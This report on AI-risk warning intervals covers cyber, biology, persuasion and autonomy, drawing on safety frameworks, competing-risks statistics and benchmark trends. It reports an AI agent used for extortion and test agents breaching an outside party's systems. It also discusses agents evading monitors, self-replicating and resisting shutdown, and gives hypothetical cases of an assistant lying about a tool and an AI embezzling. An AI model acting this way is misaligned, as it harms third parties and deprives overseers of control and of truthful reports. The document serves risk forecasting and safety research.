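# Differences in warning time between AI risks in cyber, biology, persuasion and autonomy

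## What a warning interval is and which risks it is measured for

People can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computers or make weapons. AI can also shift what large numbers of people believe, and an AI system that works by itself can act against its owners' wishes. Much planning for AI safety rests on the hope that small, visible trouble will come before trouble nobody can stop, and that society will use the time in between. A warning interval is that time for one kind of risk. It begins with an opening event, the first misuse of AI, or misbehaviour by it, that outsiders can see and recognise. It ends at a closing threshold, the level of AI capability past which the defences then in place can no longer contain harm of that kind.

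A case from computer crime shows all three. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent, a program that carries out long computer tasks by itself, to extort 17 organisations within a month. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the agent scanned thousands of remote-access points, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes for up to $500,000. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, then published an account of the campaign. If this case is the opening event, the interval starts with the publication rather than the first break-in, because outsiders could not see AI's role until then. The closing threshold is much higher, at the level where AI finds and exploits flaws faster than the owners of computer systems can repair them. If an AI system reached that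 level three years after Anthropic's account, the warning interval for cyber offence would be three years. If the first visible attack had already been at that level, the interval would be zero.

The warning interval for a domain is W = T − O, where O is the date of the opening event and T is the first date on which AI capability reaches the closing threshold. O is known once the event has happened, but T is harder to determine because it depends on how fast AI improves and how good the defences are by then. Any figure for the length of a still-open interval is therefore a forecast.

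### Four domains

Cyber offence covers theft, extortion and sabotage by computer. Misbehaviour becomes visible when investigators trace break-ins to AI. The harm from a new software flaw can usually be contained because maintainers write a repair, and users install it, before most attackers learn to exploit the flaw. Harm stops being containable when attacks come faster than repairs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the precautions each requires, describes the end point, where a single actor with working exploits for all software could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

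With biological and chemical weapons, the visible misbehaviour would be the arrest of someone who planned a poisoning and had a record of AI advice, or a botched release that investigators connect to a model. The closing threshold for this domain is biological, because nobody could contain a pathogen that infected people carry further without any more action by the attacker, whereas a chemical agent does not multiply. OpenAI also gives priority to biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. It expects that a new agent in the most dangerous class could kill millions, with "few available societal safeguards".

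Persuasion means using AI to change what people believe or do, through propaganda, fraud or long private conversation. Networks of fake accounts are its most familiar visible form. "Uncontainable" is harder to define for persuasion than for the other risks. It could mean that people misled by AI no longer accept contrary evidence, or no longer listen to anyone who could supply it. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a definition from the first version of OpenAI's framework that focused on individuals. It described content that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI has since removed persuasion from the framework, a decision that thezvi and others dispute.

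Autonomous operation concerns AI agents that work for long stretches without human direction. An agent misbehaves visibly when it leaves its test environment, gains access it was not given or evades a monitor. In 2026, agents taking a hacking test compromised an outside party's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls this the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models. Harm could not be contained if agents could no longer be shut down, and switching off one server would achieve little once copies were running on others. OpenAI uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep going.

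The domains overlap. A phishing message that tricks an employee into giving up a password uses persuasion to achieve a break-in, and Jackson and colleagues treat it as a cyber risk. OpenAI defines autonomous replication to exclude harm that relies on a capability it already tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. This separates the categories by definition, but an agent escaping from a real data centre would probably have to hack its way out. The sensible rule is to classify each case by the harm it leads to.

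### Misuse and misalignment

The same harm can come from misuse, where a person directs the AI to cause it, or from misalignment, where the AI acts beyond or against its instructions. OpenAI treats both as pathways to severe cyber harm and protects against them differently. To prevent misuse, the company trains its models to refuse harmful requests, restricts access and watches for suspicious accounts. These measures help little against misalignment, which can occur without a malicious user and can cause damage inside the company before release.

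Cyber offence can involve either misuse or misalignment. In biology the present concern is misuse, and the safeguards in OpenAI's framework reflect this difference. At the lower of its two levels, a model with dangerous biological skills needs protection against misuse, while one with dangerous cyber skills also needs protection against misalignment before the company uses it internally on a large scale. The likely reason is that a person must do the laboratory work to make a pathogen. That changes at the upper level, which includes a model that runs the equipment and completes the work without human intervention. Persuasion can also involve either risk, since a government can order propaganda and a model can manipulate its own users or the staff who oversee it. Autonomous operation is mainly a matter of misalignment, though OpenAI's definition of replication also covers an agent that somebody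 has told to spread.

This affects what an opening event is evidence of. The agent in the extortion campaign did what its user wanted, so the campaign showed how much an unskilled criminal could now do but gave no evidence about whether AI agents disobey.

### Warning shots, weak and strong

Writers on AI risk call an early, limited incident of this sort a warning shot. Evan Hubinger, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), defines a warning shot for a problem fairly strictly, as a situation in which a deployed model causes obvious, real-world harm because of that problem. A model that acts against its users after release while actively trying to escape notice would count, even if it comes nowhere near taking over the world. His definition excludes catching a model in a lie in the laboratory, but other researchers use the term more loosely and include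 laboratory findings.

Alignment researchers have also divided warning shots by severity into strong and weak. In a strong warning shot, an AI tries and fails to cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or simultaneous coups in several major governments. All lesser warning shots are weak. For example, an AI assistant that prefers to arrange meetings by email might claim that it cannot use a scheduling tool, or an AI in charge of a company might embezzle money.

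People who accept the distinction between weak and strong warning shots still differ on how much it matters, mainly because they disagree about how institutions would react. Some think weak shots make institutions moderately more cautious and only a strong one would make them much more cautious. Others think a single case of obvious harm would be enough to make companies and governments much more careful, so a lack of strong shots would matter little. The question is somewhat urgent because strong shots may never come, if a capable AI would hold back until it expected to succeed.

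An opening event must be visible to outsiders and recognisable, but it does not have to involve a deployed model, as Hubinger's definition requires. The Hugging Face incident opens an interval even though the agents were being tested, because a third party suffered a real intrusion and the public learned of it. A weak shot also opens an interval, which makes intervals longer than they would be if only failed catastrophes counted. Part of an interval may then pass without much response, if the first view of institutions is right.

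### Four terms used in measuring risk

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The measure is most directly relevant to autonomous operation, but it also applies to cyber risk because an intrusion consists of long tasks.

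Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI help than with the tools they had before. Measured uplift depends heavily on which earlier tools are used as the baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Amazon, in the policy that Jackson and colleagues summarise, compares its models with other publicly available tools. Amazon's baseline rises as rival models improve, so a company using it can truthfully report little uplift from a model that would have looked alarming against the tools of 2021.

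A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that make it work. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

Safeguards are measures to keep a capable model from doing harm: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its actions, limiting who may use it and guarding its files against theft. They work imperfectly. OpenAI reports that in one set of cyber tests, with prompts written to get round refusals, its model GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Those figures are for refusal alone, and the company adds other safeguards. Open-weight models lose most of these safeguards, because whoever runs the model decides which to keep.

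### Where developers draw their lines

Twelve AI companies published frontier safety frameworks after a 2024 summit of governments and companies in Seoul. The core rules in these frameworks require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. The frameworks now have some legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and that developers can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that calls for such a framework.

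The code requires signatories always to assess four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. These are close to the four domains compared here. Each company decides where the levels lie. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, drew a template mainly from the code, with a section for these levels, which it calls "risk tiers".

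The table compares the code with the frameworks of three developers. For OpenAI, it uses the second version, from April 2025, which the company announced it would develop further in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, it uses Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 and Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, the versions that Jackson and colleagues compared in January 2026.

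| Domain | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks from a bare goal | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Greatly enhances or automates sophisticated destructive attacks; no risk level attached | Named risk; each signatory sets its tiers |
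| Biological and chemical weapons | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process unaided | Gives enough uplift to actors with modest resources to add severe expected harm | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Named risk; each signatory sets its tiers |
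| Persuasion | None | Changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add severe expected harm | None | Named risk (harmful manipulation); each signatory sets its tiers |
| Autonomous operation | None yet for self-replication, which is under study; High and Critical levels for AI that speeds up AI research | Levels for AI that speeds up AI research; exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control | Levels for AI that automates AI research | Named risk (loss of control); each signatory sets its tiers |

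No developer in the table uses a single level of general capability for every domain. The developers disagree about which domains need a level, most of all about persuasion. OpenAI's own framework has no threshold for persuasion, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation along with the other three risks in the code. OpenAI (2026) published the latter in May to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law.

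These lines mark the point at which a company owes more protection. A careful company would set them well below the point at which protection fails, so they are not closing thresholds. OpenAI's Critical level is the nearest to one, because it represents a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and the company must halt development under the framework until it has specified adequate safeguards. Even so, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity and released it in September 2026, on the ground that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The frameworks are also loosely worded. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on how well they define the amount of risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. Stelling and colleagues also found the planned measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", which makes the last row of the table the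 least informative.

Astra also shows that one model can be at different levels in different domains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, places it at Critical in cybersecurity, at High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's models reached High in biology before they reached it in cybersecurity. OpenAI was preparing for High in biology in June 2025, and it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Its models reached Critical in cybersecurity about seven months later, in September, when biology was still at High.

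Some of that gap may come from where OpenAI set its thresholds. A Critical rating in biology depends on tests of skills such as predicting how a change to a protein affects its function. OpenAI acknowledges that it had difficulty choosing pass marks for three of the four tests it now uses. It set those three through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and for one of them it also had a statistical baseline. In cybersecurity, it could watch the model break into a hardened browser.

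## How several intervals combine

Each risk domain has its own warning interval, but people preparing for a catastrophe also need to know how long they have overall. Averaging the four intervals gives a poor answer, as the invented timeline below shows. It is measured in months from the first visible misuse of AI in any domain.

| Domain (invented figures) | Opening event | Closing threshold | Warning interval |
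|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Month 0 | Month 18 | 18 months |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months |
| Persuasion | Month 10 | Month 30 | 20 months |
| Autonomous operation | Month 6 | Month 20 | 14 months |

The mean interval is 13.5 months. The biology threshold closes first, at month 16, and anyone who watched only biology would have had two months' notice. But cyber misuse had been visible since month 0, so the people responsible for biological defences would have had 16 months' notice if they had treated it as a warning about their own domain.

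If both biology dates fall a year later, at months 26 and 28, every interval keeps its length and the mean is still 13.5 months. But the first interval to close is now the one in cyber, at month 18, after 18 months of warning in that domain. A planner therefore needs the dates as well as the lengths to work out how much time there is.

### Three rules for a combined deadline

The combined deadline depends on how many domains must pass their thresholds before a catastrophe can happen. If any one is enough, the deadline is when the first interval closes, which is month 16 in the original example. The deadline is month 18 if a catastrophe requires two domains, month 20 if it requires three, and month 30, when the last interval closes, if it requires all four.

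Engineers use the same rules to predict when machines will fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets them out in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, part of its handbook on reliability. A series system stops when its first part fails, and a parallel system runs until its last part fails. An "r out of n" system runs while at least r of its n parts work. Because r counts working parts, not failed ones, a catastrophe that requires two of the four intervals to close corresponds to a machine that needs three of its four parts.

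The rule also determines which delays help. Suppose better defences delayed biology's closing from month 16 to month 22. If one domain is enough for catastrophe, the deadline moves by only two months, because cyber then closes first. Delaying persuasion by six months would not move the deadline at all in that case. If catastrophe requires all four domains, a short delay helps only in persuasion.

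The choice of rule makes an even larger difference to probabilities. Suppose each domain has a 20% chance of having closed by a certain date, independently of the others. The chance that at least one has closed is 59%, compared with 18% for at least two, 2.7% for at least three and 0.16% for all four. Two forecasters who agree about every domain could therefore put the chance of catastrophe at 59% and 0.16%, if they disagree about which rule fits the real risks.

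### When the closing dates are uncertain

Suppose a forecaster gives all four closing dates the same normal distribution, with a mean of 24 months and a standard deviation of 6, so that each date has about a two-thirds chance of falling between months 18 and 30. The first closing is expected before month 24, because any of the four domains could close earlier than forecast. If the four dates are independent, the first comes at about month 17.8 on average.

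The dates may not be independent, since faster progress in AI generally could bring all four forward. Correlation, written ρ, measures how far they move together, from 0 for independent dates to 1 for dates that move as one. A simple model splits each domain's luck into a shared part M and a part of its own, Z:

T = 24 + 6 × (√ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Z)

M and the four Zs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The shared part moves all four dates by the same amount and averages out to zero, so only the domains' own parts can put one ahead of the rest. The lowest of four independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.03. The expected first closing is therefore the mean minus 1.03 standard deviations, with the second term shrunk by the square root:

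Expected first closing = 24 − 1.03 × 6 × √(1 − ρ)

*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) shows how to get such averages for any common correlation from the averages at zero correlation. The same method gives the averages for the second, third and last closings.

| Expected month of closing | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 1 |
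|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17.8 | 19.6 | 20.9 | 24 |
| Second | 22.2 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 24 |
| Third | 25.8 | 25.3 | 24.9 | 24 |
| Last | 30.2 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 24 |

The first closing comes 6.2 months before the mean closing date if the dates are independent, and 4.4 months before it if their correlation is 0.5. This lead is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so halving it takes a correlation of 0.75.

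When the four closing dates are correlated, the first comes later on average. This lowers the risk if one domain is enough for catastrophe, because the chance that at least one interval closes by month 12 is 8.8% for independent dates and 2.3% for perfectly correlated ones. If catastrophe requires all four domains, correlation raises the risk. The chance that all four intervals close by month 12 goes from about 1 in 3.7 million with independent dates to 2.3% with perfect correlation.

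Banks price the same effect in insurance that pays out when the first, second or a later company in a group defaults on its debts. Hull and White (2004), in *Valuation of a CDO and an nth to Default CDS*, used the shared-part equation to value this insurance for ten companies, each with about a 1% chance of default a year, and a correlation of 0.3. Five years of cover for the first default was worth 4.40% of the insured sum a year, compared with 1.39% for the second and 0.53% for the third. Raising the correlation made cover for early defaults cheaper and cover for late ones more expensive.

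Using a single correlation for all pairs of domains is a simplification. Cyber offence and autonomous operation both involve long computer tasks, so their thresholds might arrive together without the other two. As an extreme case, suppose the four domains form two independent pairs, and both intervals in a pair close at the same time. The average correlation between domains is then one third, and the expected first closing is month 20.6, compared with month 19.0 if the correlation were one third between every two domains. Similarly, when Hull and White divided their ten companies into two sectors without changing the average correlation, the effect on the first few defaults was much like that of a higher correlation.

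The 6.2-month difference between independent and perfectly correlated dates also depends on the domains having the same expected closing date. If biology's were month 12 and the others' stayed at month 24, biology would usually close first whatever the correlation, and the difference would fall to less than one month. Correlation has its largest effect on the first closing when several domains have similar expected closing dates. The strength of the correlation must be estimated from evidence, such as the scores of the same AI models on tests in different domains.

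### Learning from the first domain to close

Once one domain reaches its threshold, people will want to use that date to estimate how much time remains in the others. Statisticians who study causes of death have a similar problem. When someone dies of heart disease, nobody learns when cancer would have killed that person. Statisticians call records that give only the time and type of the first event competing-risks data.

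In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) proved that such records cannot show whether risks are independent. Tsiatis considers an animal exposed to several causes of death, each with a potential survival time, which is the age at which that cause would kill the animal if it were the only one. Researchers see only the shortest of these times and which cause it belongs to. For any data of this kind, there are independent potential survival times that would produce exactly the same data, even if researchers know exactly how often each cause kills at each age. A model that assumes independence can therefore always fit the data, so a good fit is no evidence that the risks are independent.

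A researcher who knows only which warning interval closed first, and when, cannot tell from that how long the other stayed open. For example, take two imaginary sets of AI histories. In both, the first interval always closes at month 16, and it is biology's in half the histories and cyber's in the other half. The second interval always closes one month later in one set and three years later in the other.

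Wrongly assuming that causes of death are independent can lead to large errors. In one of Tsiatis's examples, the chance that the first cause has not struck by age t₁ and the second has not struck by age t₂ is exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂). The last term links the two causes. If only the first cause existed, 37% of animals would live past age 10. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 14%, even with perfect data.

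This problem affected the debate over the American "war on cancer", which many people judged a failure because the age-adjusted death rate from cancer was about the same in 2000 as in the early 1970s. Deaths from heart disease had meanwhile fallen sharply, which may have left more people alive to die of cancer. In *Bounds in Competing Risks Models and the War on Cancer*, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2006) dropped the assumption that the two risks were independent and calculated a range of possible trends, which was fairly narrow and implied much more progress against cancer than earlier estimates had. In a working-paper version, Honoré and Lleras-Muney (2004) put the increase in time until death from cancer at about 10% for white men and 20% for white women. A similar mistake is possible with AI. If the cyber interval closed first because biological defences had improved, that would not by itself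 show that cyber defences had got worse.

Narrow ranges like these depend on some assumptions about the shape of the risks. Shih, Lo and Wilke (2026) point out in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* that without any such assumptions, the range of possible answers is usually too wide to be useful. Good forecasts for each domain would not be enough to narrow it. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2013) note in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models* that the link between two risks can remain undetermined even when researchers know the full distribution of each. They also show that researchers can recover the link by assuming it has one of several common mathematical forms.

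Another remedy is to use outside factors that affect the risks differently. Heckman and Honoré (1989), in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, worked out conditions under which such factors overcome Tsiatis's result. For AI, a rule that made DNA suppliers screen their orders might delay the closing of the biology interval without affecting the cyber interval. If the cyber interval then closed at a different time relative to the biology interval across many otherwise similar histories, researchers could learn something about the link between the two.

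Statisticians disagree about whether data can test the assumptions behind these methods. Shih and colleagues call every assumption that gives more informative results non-testable. Akhmedov (2026), in *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates*, gives a counterexample in which a model has two risks and two outside factors, each of which affects only one of the risks. Some possible data would contradict this model, though they would not show which of its assumptions was wrong. This result seems to show that Shih and colleagues' claim is too strong, but it is little help here because the method needs many cases in each group and there is only one history of AI.

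After the first interval closes, the timing of the next therefore remains quite uncertain. Suppose, using the forecast above for cyber and biology alone, that biology closes at month 16 while cyber is still open. If the dates are independent, cyber is expected to close around month 25, nine months later. If their correlation is 0.75, it is expected to close around month 20, four months later. The first closing is weak evidence about which case holds, since an observer who had thought them equally likely would now put 57% on independence.

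A second closing would be more informative. If cyber closed at month 18, the same observer would assign about a 71% probability to the correlation of 0.75. This update would come too late for cyber but could still improve the forecasts for persuasion and autonomous operation. If one domain is enough for catastrophe, there may be nobody able to use the better forecasts. A cautious planner would prepare for month 20 as soon as biology closed, since wrongly assuming independence would make the preparations five months late.

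### Fixed thresholds and separate domains

All these calculations treat the closing thresholds as fixed. In the four-domain example, biology closes at month 16 whatever anyone does after month 0. But the main reason for wanting a warning is to have time to respond, and defenders can raise the thresholds by repairing software or stockpiling vaccines. The dates in the example are therefore best read as forecasts of what happens if nobody responds.

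The calculations also keep the domains separate. In the basic competing-risk model, as NIST describes it, each process runs independently of the others. The shared part M relaxes this by letting a common cause speed up or slow down every domain, but a closing in one domain still has no effect on the others. In the example, cyber would close at month 18 even if a pandemic began at month 16. In practice, a closing in one domain could affect the others. Once AI could break into almost any computer system, an attacker might steal a model with dangerous biological skills and remove its safeguards, which would bring the biology closing forward. A disaster in biology could delay the remaining closings if governments reacted by halting AI development.

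## Whether one general ability makes the thresholds arrive together

If AI's skills at hacking, biology, persuasion and independent work came from one underlying ability, progress would bring the four closing thresholds nearer at the same time. Test scores give this idea some support. A model that does well on one benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) usually does well on others, so a single number per model can summarise much of a large table of results. That number measures the general capability factor. The stronger this factor is, the more closely the closing dates should move together.

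### Extracting a general factor from test scores

The raw material is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Principal component analysis puts the columns on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that spreads the models out the most. This sum is the first component, and its share of the total variance shows how much of the table one dimension accounts for. The second component is the weighted sum that accounts for the most of what remains, and it has no correlation with the first. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share is:

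(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

Five unrelated benchmarks give a share of 20%, five that correlate at 0.71 give 77%, and five that agree perfectly give 100%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now builds from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula:

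Predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With an invented slope of 0.2, it would score 88% on a benchmark 10 points easier and 12% on one 10 points harder. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions fit the real scores as closely as possible, so nobody decides in advance which benchmarks are hard. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks.

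The index can therefore compare models that never took the same test, but its formula allows for only one dimension. A second ability would show up only as a poor fit, whereas principal component analysis can measure it.

### How strong the factor is

Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank the same models. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as maths and coding, and 0.79 for pairs from the same category. Epoch's description of its method swaps the last two figures and gives the number of benchmarks as 15, but in both versions the correlation across categories is close to the correlation within them.

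In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of benchmark scores found one large component that explained about half of the variance. A much smaller second component was on the border of statistical significance, and the rest looked like noise. Models that scored high on the second component were good at office work on a computer but weak at vision and advanced maths. The top five were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

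*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks between 2019 and 2025. Most of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with results on all five core tests, which span knowledge, maths, coding and science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. The size of this factor depends on which tests are included, and Epoch's figure is probably lower because Epoch included video, computer use and games, and had to estimate missing scores.

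The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. Shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged two to twelve because both grow with age, and Epoch warns of the same effect in its own data. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Benchmarks that cover a long period therefore tend to correlate more strongly with one another than those that cover only recent models.

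Krakauer corrected for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model lay above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between tests was 0.71. A model that was above the trend on one test was usually above it on the others too, so the general improvement in scores over time does not fully explain the general factor.

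The factor may be weakening. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising. However, each group had only seven models, and there were too few later releases to confirm a second factor.

The figure of 0.71 is the nearest available proxy for ρ, the correlation between closing dates in the earlier forecast with four equal means. It would put the first closing at about month 20.7, 3.3 months before the mean. The true correlation could be higher, since a chip shortage would slow progress in every domain. It could also be lower, since each domain has its own defences and dangerous abilities are more varied than tests of maths and code.

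Why the factor exists also makes a large difference to warning intervals. Epoch describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability underlies all the others, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want all of them and developers pay for each. Benchmark scores look much the same in both, but in the contingent world a developer could improve a model's coding while holding back dangerous biology skills, which would arrive anyway in the deep world. Epoch regards the Claudiness component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models turned out unexceptional at advanced maths.

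### Predictable dates can be far apart

A perfect general factor would let us predict each threshold's date from the others, but it would not make the thresholds arrive together. Suppose that AI can now do one-hour tasks, and that the closing threshold is eight-hour tasks in one domain and 64-hour tasks in another. Task length must then double three times to reach the first threshold and six times to reach the second.

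| Time for each doubling | First threshold | Second threshold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | Month 14 | Month 28 | 14 months |
| 8 months | Month 24 | Month 48 | 24 months |

One ability determines both dates in this example, so anyone who knew the two task lengths and saw the first threshold crossed at month 14 could predict that the second would be crossed at month 28. The dates are still 14 months apart. Faster progress makes both dates earlier and shortens the gap between them, whereas shared luck in the earlier model moved every date by the same number of months.

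The calculation assumes that every doubling takes equally long, which is doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another. If so, forecasters can trust the ranking of models more than any estimate of how much further models must improve to reach a threshold.

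### Time horizons in different domains

Time horizons allow a direct test because they put different skills on the same scale. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated them from nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In science questions, contest maths and software, the best models of early 2025 had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were growing about as fast but were 40 to 100 times shorter.

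A 40- to 100-fold gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 21 to 27 months, in line with METR's own estimate that computer use was about two years behind. But inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of failures on one computer-use benchmark, so a developer who fixed the clicking might close much of the gap at once. METR also found much slower progress in one domain, where Tesla's software was taking about 20 months to double the time between failures.

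For cyber offence, the best series comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It estimates how long human experts would need for each of its hacking tasks, then calculates each model's 80% time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks over a similar period, using METR's data. A separate study by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

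| Skill | Doubling time | Time for an eightfold increase | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest maths | About 3 months | 9 months | METR |
| Software | 4.2 months | 13 months | AISI, from METR's data |
| Cyber offence, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 14 months | AISI |
| Cyber offence since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
| Cyber offence, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 24 months | AISI |
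| Self-driving (time between failures) | About 20 months | 60 months | METR |

Software and cyber offence are improving at similar enough rates to fit a shared factor, as expected, since hacking is largely a software skill. AISI's estimate of the doubling time is approximate because experts had attempted just over a third of the tasks, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer. Leaving out any one model gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models that AISI tested after making the estimate, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above the trend.

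Newer results suggest that a doubling time of 4.7 months is too long. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, found that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14. That increase equals 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the February pace. Newer models gained more from the higher limit than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at that limit. If the doubling time was still 4.7 months at the lower limit, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one, and an eightfold increase would take nine months instead of 14. Comparisons between domains can therefore mislead if the testers set different token limits.

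METR faces a similar problem with long tasks. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The title of its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment than on coding. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

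Forecasters have a better estimate of how fast AI capabilities are improving than of their current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. That is 1.2 doublings, or between five and six months at AISI's February pace. An equal error in two domains would not change the gap between them, but the times come from different experts in each domain, so the errors may differ.

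### Whether the Mythos jump was general

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026, is a test of how far capability in one domain can advance by itself. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into a separate index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

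A jump in general ability should have put Mythos as far ahead on Epoch's general index as it was on the cyber index. Epoch had published no general score for Mythos, but according to Benjamin Todd, outside parties believed that it was on trend. Mythos could be on trend there and still be ahead on the cyber index because the general index contains almost no cyber tests. The cyber index rescales cyber scores to grow at the general pace, so it can show a single jump but not whether cyber skills have improved faster than general ability over many years.

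METR's software results are weak evidence for the same conclusion. Including Mythos shortened AISI's estimate of the software doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. METR had tested an early version of Mythos, and METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well.

GPT-5.5 makes the case less clear because it was also ahead of the cyber trend in the same month, and Anthropic's choices alone cannot explain another company's result. Both companies may have benefited from similar work on coding agents, which would help with exploits more than with biology or persuasion. On balance, the jump looks largely specific to cyber, but that conclusion depends on outsiders' estimates of Mythos's general score.

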